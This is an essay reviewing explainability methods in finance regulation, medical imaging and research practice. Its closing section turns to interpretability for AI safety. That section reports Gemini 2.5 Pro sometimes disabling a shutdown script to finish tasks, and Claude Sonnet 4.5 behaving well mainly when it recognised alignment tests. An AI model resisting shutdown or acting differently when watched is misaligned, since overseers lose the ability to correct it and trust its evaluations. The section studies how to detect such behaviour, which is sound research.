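The suggested sentence would fit this customer, even though the vehicle lowered the premium. A customer who read "vehicle type, 30%" as a reason for the high price might sell the vehicle, which was the only thing keeping the price down. An insurer could therefore follow the supervisors' example closely and still mislead its customers, because the conversion drops the direction given by the original scores.

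Most official guidance names methods that companies already used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that UK financial firms used feature importance and SHAP more than other methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend that supervisors' guidelines should "reflect industry practices and adapt as these evolve". This keeps guidance realistic, but it can also make a default harder to replace, because supervisors record that banks use SHAP and other banks then find it in the supervisors' papers.

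SHAP was already popular before most of this guidance appeared, so regulation probably did more to preserve its lead than to create it. Compliance is also a minor motive for most users, with only 8.8% of surveyed practitioners naming it as a goal. Regulation is likely to have a larger effect in banks and insurers, which have to satisfy regulators whatever their data scientists prefer.

### From a list of techniques to a "SHAP test"

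*Managing explanations* shows how this happens even when the people writing the guidance are careful. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six model risk documents from five countries, which cover how banks should develop, check and monitor their models. Only a couple mention explainability explicitly. Most instead call for clear documentation, an assessment of whether a model's design is sound, and validation by people who did not build it. The six include US guidance from 2011, which the agencies revised in 2026, after the paper came out.

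The paper fills the gap by describing what banks could use. It lists decision trees and additive models as models that people can read directly. For other models it names SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. It then sets out five limitations of explanation techniques:

- an explanation may not match what the model did;
- a small change in the input may produce a very different explanation;
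- an explanation may not hold for a wider population;
- nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete;
- a misleading explanation can look plausible.

These admissions are serious and fit the instability that tests found in LIME and SHAP. The paper is less reliable on how the methods work. A footnote wrongly describes LIME as giving higher weights to the risk factors that produce outputs more similar to the original data. LIME's weights apply to altered copies of the input, and a factor gets a large coefficient if changing it changes the output a lot. A supervisor who learned LIME from the footnote could take its charts to mean almost the opposite of what they show.

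Pérez-Cruz and colleagues name specific methods, but suggest that one may not be enough for a complex model and that different audiences may need different ones. A customer, for example, may be better served by a counterfactual, such as being told that the bank would have approved a mortgage if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower. Supervisors could also set higher standards for riskier uses and ask developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on a simpler one.

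Their boldest proposal would let banks use some models that do not meet the explainability standard. Such a model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, and its shortfall in explainability would have to be limited. The bank would also need other safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, human oversight and a way to shut the model down. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict the types of loan they cover or set a stricter minimum for the result. Most of these safeguards test the model directly, so they would still work even if every explanation of it were wrong.

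CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, summarises the paper fairly. It names all three explanation techniques and repeats that they can be unstable and inaccurate, with no reference truth to judge them against. Yet its advice to banks includes an independent review with "SHAP/LIME tests" and leaves out counterfactuals, which the paper had suggested for customers.

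The commentary also advises banks to train staff in the techniques' limits, validate systems regularly and document exemptions, so following all of its advice would involve much more than producing two charts. The English text is a machine translation, and "tests" may be imprecise. Still, people are most likely to copy the checklist from such an article, and "SHAP/LIME tests" is the only item on this one that names a tool.

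The word "tests" is misleading because neither method has a result that counts as failing. SHAP returns scores for any model, including one that discriminates or one with random weights. A reviewer could turn the scores into a test by stating beforehand what would count as a problem, but a checklist that asks only for SHAP doesn't require this. For instance, the reviewer could rebuild the model's predictions from the scores, as Selbæk and Hammer did, and reject the explanation if the rebuilt predictions differ too much from the model's own.

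It is also narrower than what the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, has looked at. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA examines explainability in more depth when a bank has to justify decisions to clients, investors or others. It considers either what drives an application or how the application behaves under different conditions. A bank can test that behaviour by changing the inputs and running the model, without using an explanation method.

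Guides for engineers narrow the law in a similar way. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links several parts of Article 13 to "explainability techniques". Such techniques may help, but Article 13 also requires information about accuracy, foreseeable risks, performance for particular groups and suitable input data. A deployer may need those facts more than a ranking of the model's inputs. For example, if a lending model is much less accurate for self-employed applicants, the ranking might not show this.

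### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

A developer who explains a model to a colleague usually wants the colleague to find its faults, but a lender that explains a refusal to someone who might sue has an incentive to hide them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference undermines many legal uses of explanation methods. Complex models have no single correct post-hoc explanation, and the party with something to hide chooses the model, the method and its settings.

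Even a lender that calculates everything correctly has room to manoeuvre. Suppose its model adds 6 risk points if an applicant both rents and lives in a flagged area, and 3.5 points for an existing loan. An applicant with all three characteristics gets 9.5 points and suspects that the lender discriminates by area. The lender uses exact Shapley values but can choose the person with whom it compares the applicant:

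| Comparison | Flagged area | Renting | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner elsewhere, no loan | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Homeowner in the same area, no loan | 0 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Renter elsewhere, no loan | 6 | 0 | 3.5 |

Each row adds up to 9.5. The lender can pick the second row, explain that it compared the applicant with a neighbour, and report that the area contributed nothing. It would not have to lie or tamper with the software. The applicant could not discover the other rows without access to the model.

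Bordt and colleagues also argue that outsiders need access to the model to check the explanation, and that once they have access they hardly need the explanation. A regulator with access could change the applicant's area, run the model again and see the risk fall by 6 points. It could also compare refusal rates between areas.

The Austrian phone customer had a similar problem. The Vienna court that referred her case noted strong signs that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her was untrue. It included a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The company had also told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not help her work out what had happened. A court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, her value for each factor, and other people's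 scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

The Court of Justice did not give her all of that. It ruled that a company which claims trade secrets, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot rule out access in advance. This partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because the customer's lack of access matters less if a neutral party can examine the model for her. But, as they would point out, that party has better options than a SHAP chart.

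A supervisor might reply that an imperfect method is still worth requiring because other people can repeat it. If the supervisor specified Shapley values, the comparison group, the software version and the random seed, it could rerun the calculation and catch a lender that had reported something else. In the example, the lender could no longer choose its row, and the supervisor could compare refusals across lenders. If each lender were free to choose the most suitable method, a lender that wanted to mislead people would use that freedom to do so.

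This is a good argument for specifying a whole procedure, but a much weaker one for naming only a method. A rule that accepts "Shapley values or LIME" allows every row of the table, plus whatever LIME gives at each kernel width. The supervisors' papers name the methods without specifying the settings, which gives lenders an officially recognised tool but does little to provide the checking by supervisors that could justify that recognition.

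A fully specified procedure would have weaknesses too. A lender that knew the procedure could design its model to look harmless under it, much as Slack and colleagues did with LIME and SHAP. The procedure might also not suit the question. If the supervisor chose the first row, every lender would report 3 points for the flagged area, although moving elsewhere would lower this applicant's risk by 6 points.

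Counterfactuals are easier to check. If the lender tells the applicant that a homeowner with otherwise identical details would have been approved, a court can verify this by running the model once, without any dispute over background data. The lender can still choose a true counterfactual that draws attention away from the area, so an applicant who suspects discrimination should be able to choose which change the court tests.

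European standards could soon make these choices more binding. A developer that follows an official harmonised standard under the AI Act is generally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The EU postponed Article 13 partly because the standards were late. If a standard only listed acceptable techniques, developers would have a legal reason to pick one from the list even when it suited the task badly. A standard could instead require them to state which question an explanation answers and to check the answer by changing inputs and rerunning the model. Supervisors could then check compliance without naming a method.

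## Do people choose these methods by imitation or on merit?

Official guidance mostly names methods that companies already used, so it can't explain how those methods first became popular. People may have copied one another, picked whatever took the least effort, satisfied somebody's demand for an explanation, or chosen the method that worked best. Each possibility predicts something different about the reasons people give, how much their choices vary, and what they do when a method fails a test.

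| Explanation | Reasons people would give | Choice of method across tasks | After a relevant failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Popularity, or what colleagues use | The same throughout a community | Little change until respected people switch |
| Low cost | Ease, documentation, speed | The same wherever the software runs | A switch only if the replacement is about as easy |
| Obligation | A regulator, client or reviewer asked for it | Concentrated where someone demands explanations | Little change until the demand changes |
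| Merit | Evidence from tests | Different methods for different questions | Decline, or retreat to tasks where the method passed |

Public evidence can end a cascade, so the first row is based on the assumption that most users never hear about the failed test. The explanations also overlap, because a method's popularity makes it easier to use.

### The reasons users give

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used a post-hoc explanation method. Nine more respondents had used only readable models and serve as a comparison group. Everyone could give several reasons for their choice.

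| Reason for choosing the method | Users of post-hoc methods (34) | Users of readable models only (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Popular | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| Easy interface for the end user | 23.5% | 33.3% |

Among the 34 respondents, ease and popularity were both much more common reasons than research. Sixteen named popularity and only 10 named research, so at least six picked a popular method without citing research behind it. Popularity can be a good reason, since readers understand a familiar chart more quickly, and some respondents who named it may also have checked the research.

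The nine users of readable models named ease and popularity about as often as users of post-hoc methods did, but cited research more than twice as often. If the groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap this large in that direction about 5% of the time. The nine were also more experienced. If the gap is real, popularity influences both groups to a similar degree, and users of post-hoc methods either have fewer good studies to rely on or pay less attention to them.

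Only three of the 34 people (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal. Far more wanted to understand patterns in their data (58.8%), increase trust (58.8%) or debug a model (52.9%). This is evidence that obligation doesn't generally explain why people choose these methods, but 70.6% of the 34 worked in academia, so the finding may not apply to banks.

The survey also provides evidence against a single default. Respondents mentioned feature attribution techniques 24 times and named 16 different ones, so no technique can have had more than nine mentions. By contrast, SHAP had a 91% share of the business papers that Ragodos and colleagues collected. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that the variety in the survey may reflect real differences between tasks. It may also reflect confusion, since 23.5% of respondents said they did not know which method to choose.

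To choose on merit, people need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, but 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Respondents checked explanations against expert knowledge (44.1%), with sanity checks suited to their field (38.2%), with a quantitative measure (35.3%), or with a user study (11.8%). Another 14.7% did no check because the explanations matched what they expected, and 8.8% did no check and were unsure whether the explanations were correct.

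Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped at least moderately, and only one person reported no help at all. Some of this benefit is probably real, but an explanation can also increase trust without being correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

### An obligation to explain, but not to use SHAP

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 experts on language technology, ten of them from industry. The researchers had approached 94 people, partly through existing contacts, so this sample is also small and self-selected. Eight of the 15 used SHAP, seven used LIME, and six used gradient-based methods. Only four said their methods were good enough for their goals.

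This dissatisfaction is compatible with choosing on merit, because the best available method may still be poor. Most of the projects the experts described sorted texts into categories, a task that suits SHAP and LIME fairly well. Some experts had also compared SHAP and LIME with other methods, which they would have had little reason to do if they were merely copying others. Others complained that packages were poorly maintained and that the methods took too much memory and computing time.

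Obligation appears more important in the interviews than in the survey. For seven of the 15 interviewees, explainability was a main project requirement, and several said that clients or users would not trust a model without it. There is no sign that these clients asked for SHAP by name. Someone who must produce an explanation but isn't told which kind may well choose the easiest or most familiar one.

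In medical research, even the general demand for explanations seems weak. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which covers work on ordinary photographs, found that 47 of 127 did. If journals or regulators had insisted on explanations, these shares would be much higher.

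### Whether users can judge what they see

Users might still discover a method's merits by working with it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well data scientists read the charts from two packages, SHAP and InterpretML. SHAP was applied to a model made of many decision trees, while InterpretML trained an additive model, which people can read directly as one curve per input. Both models were about equally accurate at predicting who earned more than $50,000.

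The researchers first watched 11 data scientists work with data that contained planted problems. For instance, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts. Only four of the 11 noticed something wrong. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user reasoned that a "publicly available tool... must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values but noted that the tool was popular and decided the chart made sense.

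The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of the 197 rated the model as ready for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score on the chart for a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

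Kaur and colleagues' results show that popularity can make people trust a chart they don't understand, and that experience with a method may teach them little about whether it suits their task. Because the tools were assigned at random, the results don't show why people choose SHAP. InterpretML's users read their charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP's users did, yet SHAP became the usual choice in business research, where people could have trained a readable model instead. Data scientists with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more cautious about deployment, so some users can judge what they see.

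When methods disagree, users have to choose between them openly. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The disagreement was severe for a network that sorted news stories, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

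The researchers then showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for a network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven inputs. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input, the least popular method, in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory, stability or publication date, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, participants said that LIME or SHAP was better for tabular data, and one of them gave as a reason that SHAP was more commonly used.

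Preferring KernelSHAP was reasonable here, because seven inputs have only 128 combinations and the researchers had computed exact Shapley values. But the task did not specify what decision the explanation should support, so participants could hardly choose by suitability. Many chose by plausibility, picking the explanation that looked right to them.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules or no way of settling disagreements. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no clear method, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. Some of the personal rules were not arbitrary, such as preferring well-documented packages or sounder theory, though these preferences are no substitute for testing the explanations.

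### How often researchers test explanations on people

Users who can't judge a method themselves could rely on published tests, but tests with people are scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

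The true share is almost certainly higher, because a paper can include a user study without using those words in its abstract. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, among 274 candidate papers read in full. Another 967 papers had been excluded because they concerned other fields. If user studies were as common among those, the total would be about 370, nearly three times Suh and colleagues' count and about 2% of their 18,254 papers.

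The share of papers with a user study is even higher at leading conferences. From approximate counts, Moshkovitz and colleagues put it at 11% for machine learning conferences and, in 2025, at about 19% for a computer vision conference and 20% for a language conference. Still, at least four in five papers in each of these collections had no user study.

Not every method needs a user study. A developer needs no participants to check whether an attribution predicts the effect of changing an input. But a claim that an explanation helps doctors or loan applicants has to be tested with them. Some existing user studies are also weak. Suh and colleagues found 13 that did not report how many people took part, and many that did little more than ask participants whether an explanation was explainable.

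### What people did after the bad news

Guided Backpropagation failed the 2018 sanity checks, while Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed. If researchers respond to evidence, they should since have moved from Guided Backpropagation to the other two methods. Recent reviews of medical imaging support only half of this prediction.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found Grad-CAM or a closely related method in 21 of 32 studies, and Integrated Gradients or conventional saliency maps in four. In the review of oral cancer photographs, 31 of the 47 studies with explanations used Grad-CAM and three used saliency maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of explanation methods, of which 36 were Grad-CAM and six were SHAP. The first two reviews don't count Guided Backpropagation separately. If they include it under saliency maps,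 it accounts for at most a few studies in each.

Guided Backpropagation therefore seems rare now, at least in these fields, but the reviews have no counts from before 2018 that would show whether it declined. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) still described it as one of the available techniques. The plain gradient passed the same test as Grad-CAM and is about as rare as Guided Backpropagation, so the test result can't be the main reason for Grad-CAM's success.

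Reviewers mostly attribute the popularity of these methods to convenience. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* calls Grad-CAM the de facto baseline, with 9 of 19 studies using it in 2026, and says researchers value it because it is simple and works on any convolutional network. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* attributes the dominance of Grad-CAM and SHAP largely to ease of use and versatility. But convenience isn't the whole explanation, because the plain gradient is even simpler. Grad-CAM also marks a region that a doctor can compare with the diseased area, and it generally did best of the seven methods that Saporta and colleagues compared with radiologists.

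Later criticism of Grad-CAM and similar methods had less visible effect. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested how well eight common techniques located disease on chest X-rays, whether they responded to randomised weights, and whether they gave consistent results. Every technique failed at least one test, and all were worse at locating disease than networks trained for that task. The paper recommended using such networks whenever location is the goal. Grad-CAM nevertheless remained the most common choice in the later reviews.

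One possible reason is how much work the replacement takes. A researcher can switch from Guided Backpropagation to Grad-CAM in minutes, but training a network to locate disease requires images in which experts have marked the abnormalities. The same comparison is possible for SHAP and sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

| Method and use | Better-tested replacement | Extra work | Use after the criticism |
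|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation, to show what an image network relies on | Grad-CAM | Almost none | Apparently rare |
| Grad-CAM, to locate disease | A detection or segmentation network | Experts must mark many images | Still the most common method |
| SAEs, to detect a known concept | A linear probe | Some labelled examples | Defenders now recommend SAEs mainly for discovery |
| SHAP, to estimate how inputs affect an outcome in the world | Ordinary regression | Very little | Still common in business research |

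The first three rows fit the idea that people abandon a criticised method when an alternative is easy to adopt, although three cases are too few to establish this. SHAP is the exception, since business researchers already know regression but often still read SHAP scores as facts about the world. Some of these researchers may have copied a familiar chart from earlier papers. Others may not have realised that the chart doesn't address their question, and so saw no reason to replace it.

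The negative results on SAEs appeared only in 2025, so less is known about their effect. Before those results, mechanistic interpretability's share of explainability papers was growing. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' counts, it rose from one year to the next at all three conferences, from 18% to 23%, 8% to 17%, and 20% to 30%. Work on SAEs has continued since the criticism. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reviewed 138 studies, mostly from 2024 to 2026, but that total doesn't show whether the pace rose or fell afterward.

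Claims about SAEs have changed more clearly. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all concern known concepts and do not weaken the case for using SAEs to discover unknown ones. Narrowing the claim in this way is what one would expect if people chose methods on merit, provided that SAEs really do better at discovery. But it is also a convenient defence, because success at discovery is harder to measure.

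Two papers from November 2026 show how researchers can keep using a criticised tool. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* uses an SAE to study the internals of a model trained on its own output, and cites the unfavourable results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Heap and colleagues. *Explanations that Transfer* uses SAEs to make medical search systems easier to interpret and compares them with the original systems. With one system and 256 active latents, the search score rose from 52.8 to 59.9 on one collection of texts but fell on the other five, in one case from 84.9 to 80.5. Readers can therefore see how making the system more interpretable affects its search performance, which few early demonstrations of SAEs made possible.

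### How strong the case for imitation is

The case that researchers choose saliency maps by imitation is weak. Grad-CAM is popular mostly because it takes little compute, and partly because it locates disease relatively well. Researchers may also copy it from earlier papers on the same disease, but the reviews don't record why anyone chose it.

Imitation is a less likely explanation for the use of LIME, because most users have moved to SHAP. The seven language experts who used LIME did so even though its main package had had no new release since 2020. Some may have kept it out of habit, but LIME suits a developer looking for suspicious words in a text classifier, and several of them were doing something close to that.

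Some uses of SHAP provide the best evidence of bandwagon adoption. Its strengths are enough to explain why an analyst would choose it for tree models, where it is fast, or for nearly additive models, which it summarizes well. Those strengths don't explain why researchers use it to learn what customers want, or why a user who doesn't understand the scores would be reassured by the package's popularity. Imitation probably contributes a good deal to both, along with misunderstanding.

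Imitation may have mattered more when SAE use was first growing than it does now. Few studies compared SAEs with simpler methods before 2025, so it is hard to tell whether early users were copying others or making a reasonable bet on a new method. After more comparisons appeared, at least some researchers changed what they used SAEs for.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In a better study, researchers would watch people choose a method and then measure whether the choice helped. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) recommends starting from a concrete use and testing explanations with real users alongside alternatives that involve no explanation. Researchers could give data scientists a loan model with known faults and ask each person one question, such as what an applicant should change or whether the model disadvantages a group. The methods available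 to them would include SHAP, LIME, a counterfactual method, and rerunning the model with changed inputs.

The researchers would then vary four conditions at random, one for each explanation of dominance:

- whether the menu shows how many people use each method (imitation);
- whether every method takes one line of code, or only SHAP does (low cost);
- whether a fictional supervisor has asked for an "explainability report" (obligation);
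- whether the menu shows how each method did on a test relevant to the question (merit).

The study would mainly measure how much each condition changes people's choices. It would also measure how often they reach the right answer, which the researchers would know because they had built the faults into the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who choose SHAP, the study would need about 170 people with a given condition and 170 without it. The same 340 people could be used to test all four conditions, since the researchers would assign each condition independently. This sample would be less than twice the size of the one Kaur and colleagues surveyed.

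An experiment like this can't show how today's defaults arose, because people may choose differently in their own work. To find out, someone would have to count how often each method is used by year and task, and follow the same researchers before and after evidence that a method fails is published. Guided Backpropagation would be a good first case. If researchers who cited the 2018 test dropped the method sooner than similar researchers who did not, the evidence probably influenced them. If both groups dropped it at the same time, they were more likely following everyone else to Grad-CAM.

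## Choosing interpretability tools for safety work

A developer who uses SHAP on a loan model can compare the scores with what lenders already know about credit, or check them by changing an input. People who test advanced AI systems for safety often have neither option. They may want to know whether a model has a hidden objective, or behaves well only because it has recognised a test, but nobody knows in advance what such a fault looks like inside a network. A company may also release a model because the tool found nothing.

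How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how often the tool finds a fault that is there. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault and the tool never raises a false alarm:

| Share of real faults the tool finds | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a fault that no one has described. A positive finding is easier to use than a negative one because researchers can follow it up with other methods. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

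A shared default makes this worse. If two teams use different tools that each find half of all faults and miss faults independently, two clean results lower the risk to 2.7%. If both teams use the same tool, the second result may repeat the first and leave the risk at 5.3%.

### Faults the user does not suspect

Three of the researchers behind the 2018 sanity checks later tested whether explanations expose a fault that the user isn't looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the faults themselves. In one task, a network sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty stage, so the network learned to predict "pre-puberty" from the tag. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred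 background, and repeated the experiment on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. A sound network switched less than 10% of the time. They then drew saliency maps for images containing the cue and used structural similarity to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the cue. For the tag, the scores were:

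| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag whether or not the network relies on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient pointed to the tag slightly more clearly for the sound network than for the faulty one. Seeing the tag highlighted therefore gives someone little more than a reason to remove it and run the network again.

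Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains it. On images without the cue, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for the faulty and sound networks (a similarity of 0.75 on the hand X-rays). The other methods' maps were less alike, at 0.35 to 0.39, but this is little help in detecting the fault, because noisy maps from two separately trained networks differ anyway and a real user has no sound network to compare with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

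The researchers also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. Some participants saw explanations from TCAV, a method that measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

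| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The explanations helped somewhat. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw any of the explanations rated the faulty model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the warned TCAV users rejected the faulty model. TCAV needs a concept to test, so it suits people who already have a suspicion.

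This helps explain why LIME did so well with the wolves and huskies, where the snow was visible in the photographs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It offers a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task, which structural similarity can't do because it applies only to images.

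### Faults in plain view

Even an explanation that shows a model's fault may not protect the person reading it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two patients without help and six with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations.

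Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from there, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, adding explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a range that includes both a moderate benefit and a small harm. Clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations were still clearly less accurate than they had been without AI.

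According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed clinicians the information they needed to spot the bias, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Regulators had called for explanations as a safeguard against this kind of error.

A smaller study of specialists also found little benefit from the maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

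Safety researchers may do better than a clinician working through a survey, because they have more time and know more about neural networks. But the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched also had relevant training, and they missed most of the planted problems. Planting a fault and checking whether the intended users find it with the tool is safer than assuming they will.

### Two laboratories change course

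Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had made "significant tactical errors" in this work. They had mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Better designs kept improving that score, but nobody could say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low it had to be for the SAE to be useful.

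The researchers learned far more from specific tasks, such as testing sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on unfamiliar data. They still valued SAEs for discovery but did not think them useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them.

The team now starts from the safety problem it ultimately wants to solve and picks a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for that problem on today's models. A proxy is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had made progress on the real problem. They then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model differently, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and develop something more elaborate only if those fail.

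In one case, the researchers did not need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would shut down before finishing a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This fits the explanation that the model was confused, but a model with a weak preference for finishing its work might also yield to a firmer order.

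Their leading example came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. One can get such a direction by running the model on a prompt that describes a test and a matching prompt that doesn't, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. When the team subtracted this direction from the model's activations during the same tests, misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

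Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat this kind of steering, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions. Neither 0% nor 8% is the model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. The 8% figure could be too low because the intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or too high because pushing activations hard in any direction can disturb a model. The natural control for this disturbance is to steer in a random direction with the same strength.

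A year later Anthropic's team announced a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is a series of incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, after which investigators needed to know what had driven the model's decisions.

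Both teams changed course partly because of their own results, as one would expect if they were choosing on merit. But their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because the DeepMind team built its argument around work by Lindsey's group and thanked him for comments on the draft. The two groups also differ on method. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but is wary of letting them guide the research.

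### The case for full understanding

In a comment on DeepMind's post, the researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing projects by their expected impact. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have been wrong to consider only plans likely to work within ten years. He worried that a generation of safety researchers had settled for modest reductions in risk and might forget that a real science of intelligence is possible. He later clarified that he mainly had other safety work in mind, and that DeepMind's programme was more principled than most of it.

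Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda and colleagues concede that open-ended science may produce the rare, very large successes, and they want part of the field to keep pursuing it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, from a 2025 survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff work on the ambitious programme, and lists Chris Olah and Leo Gao among others.

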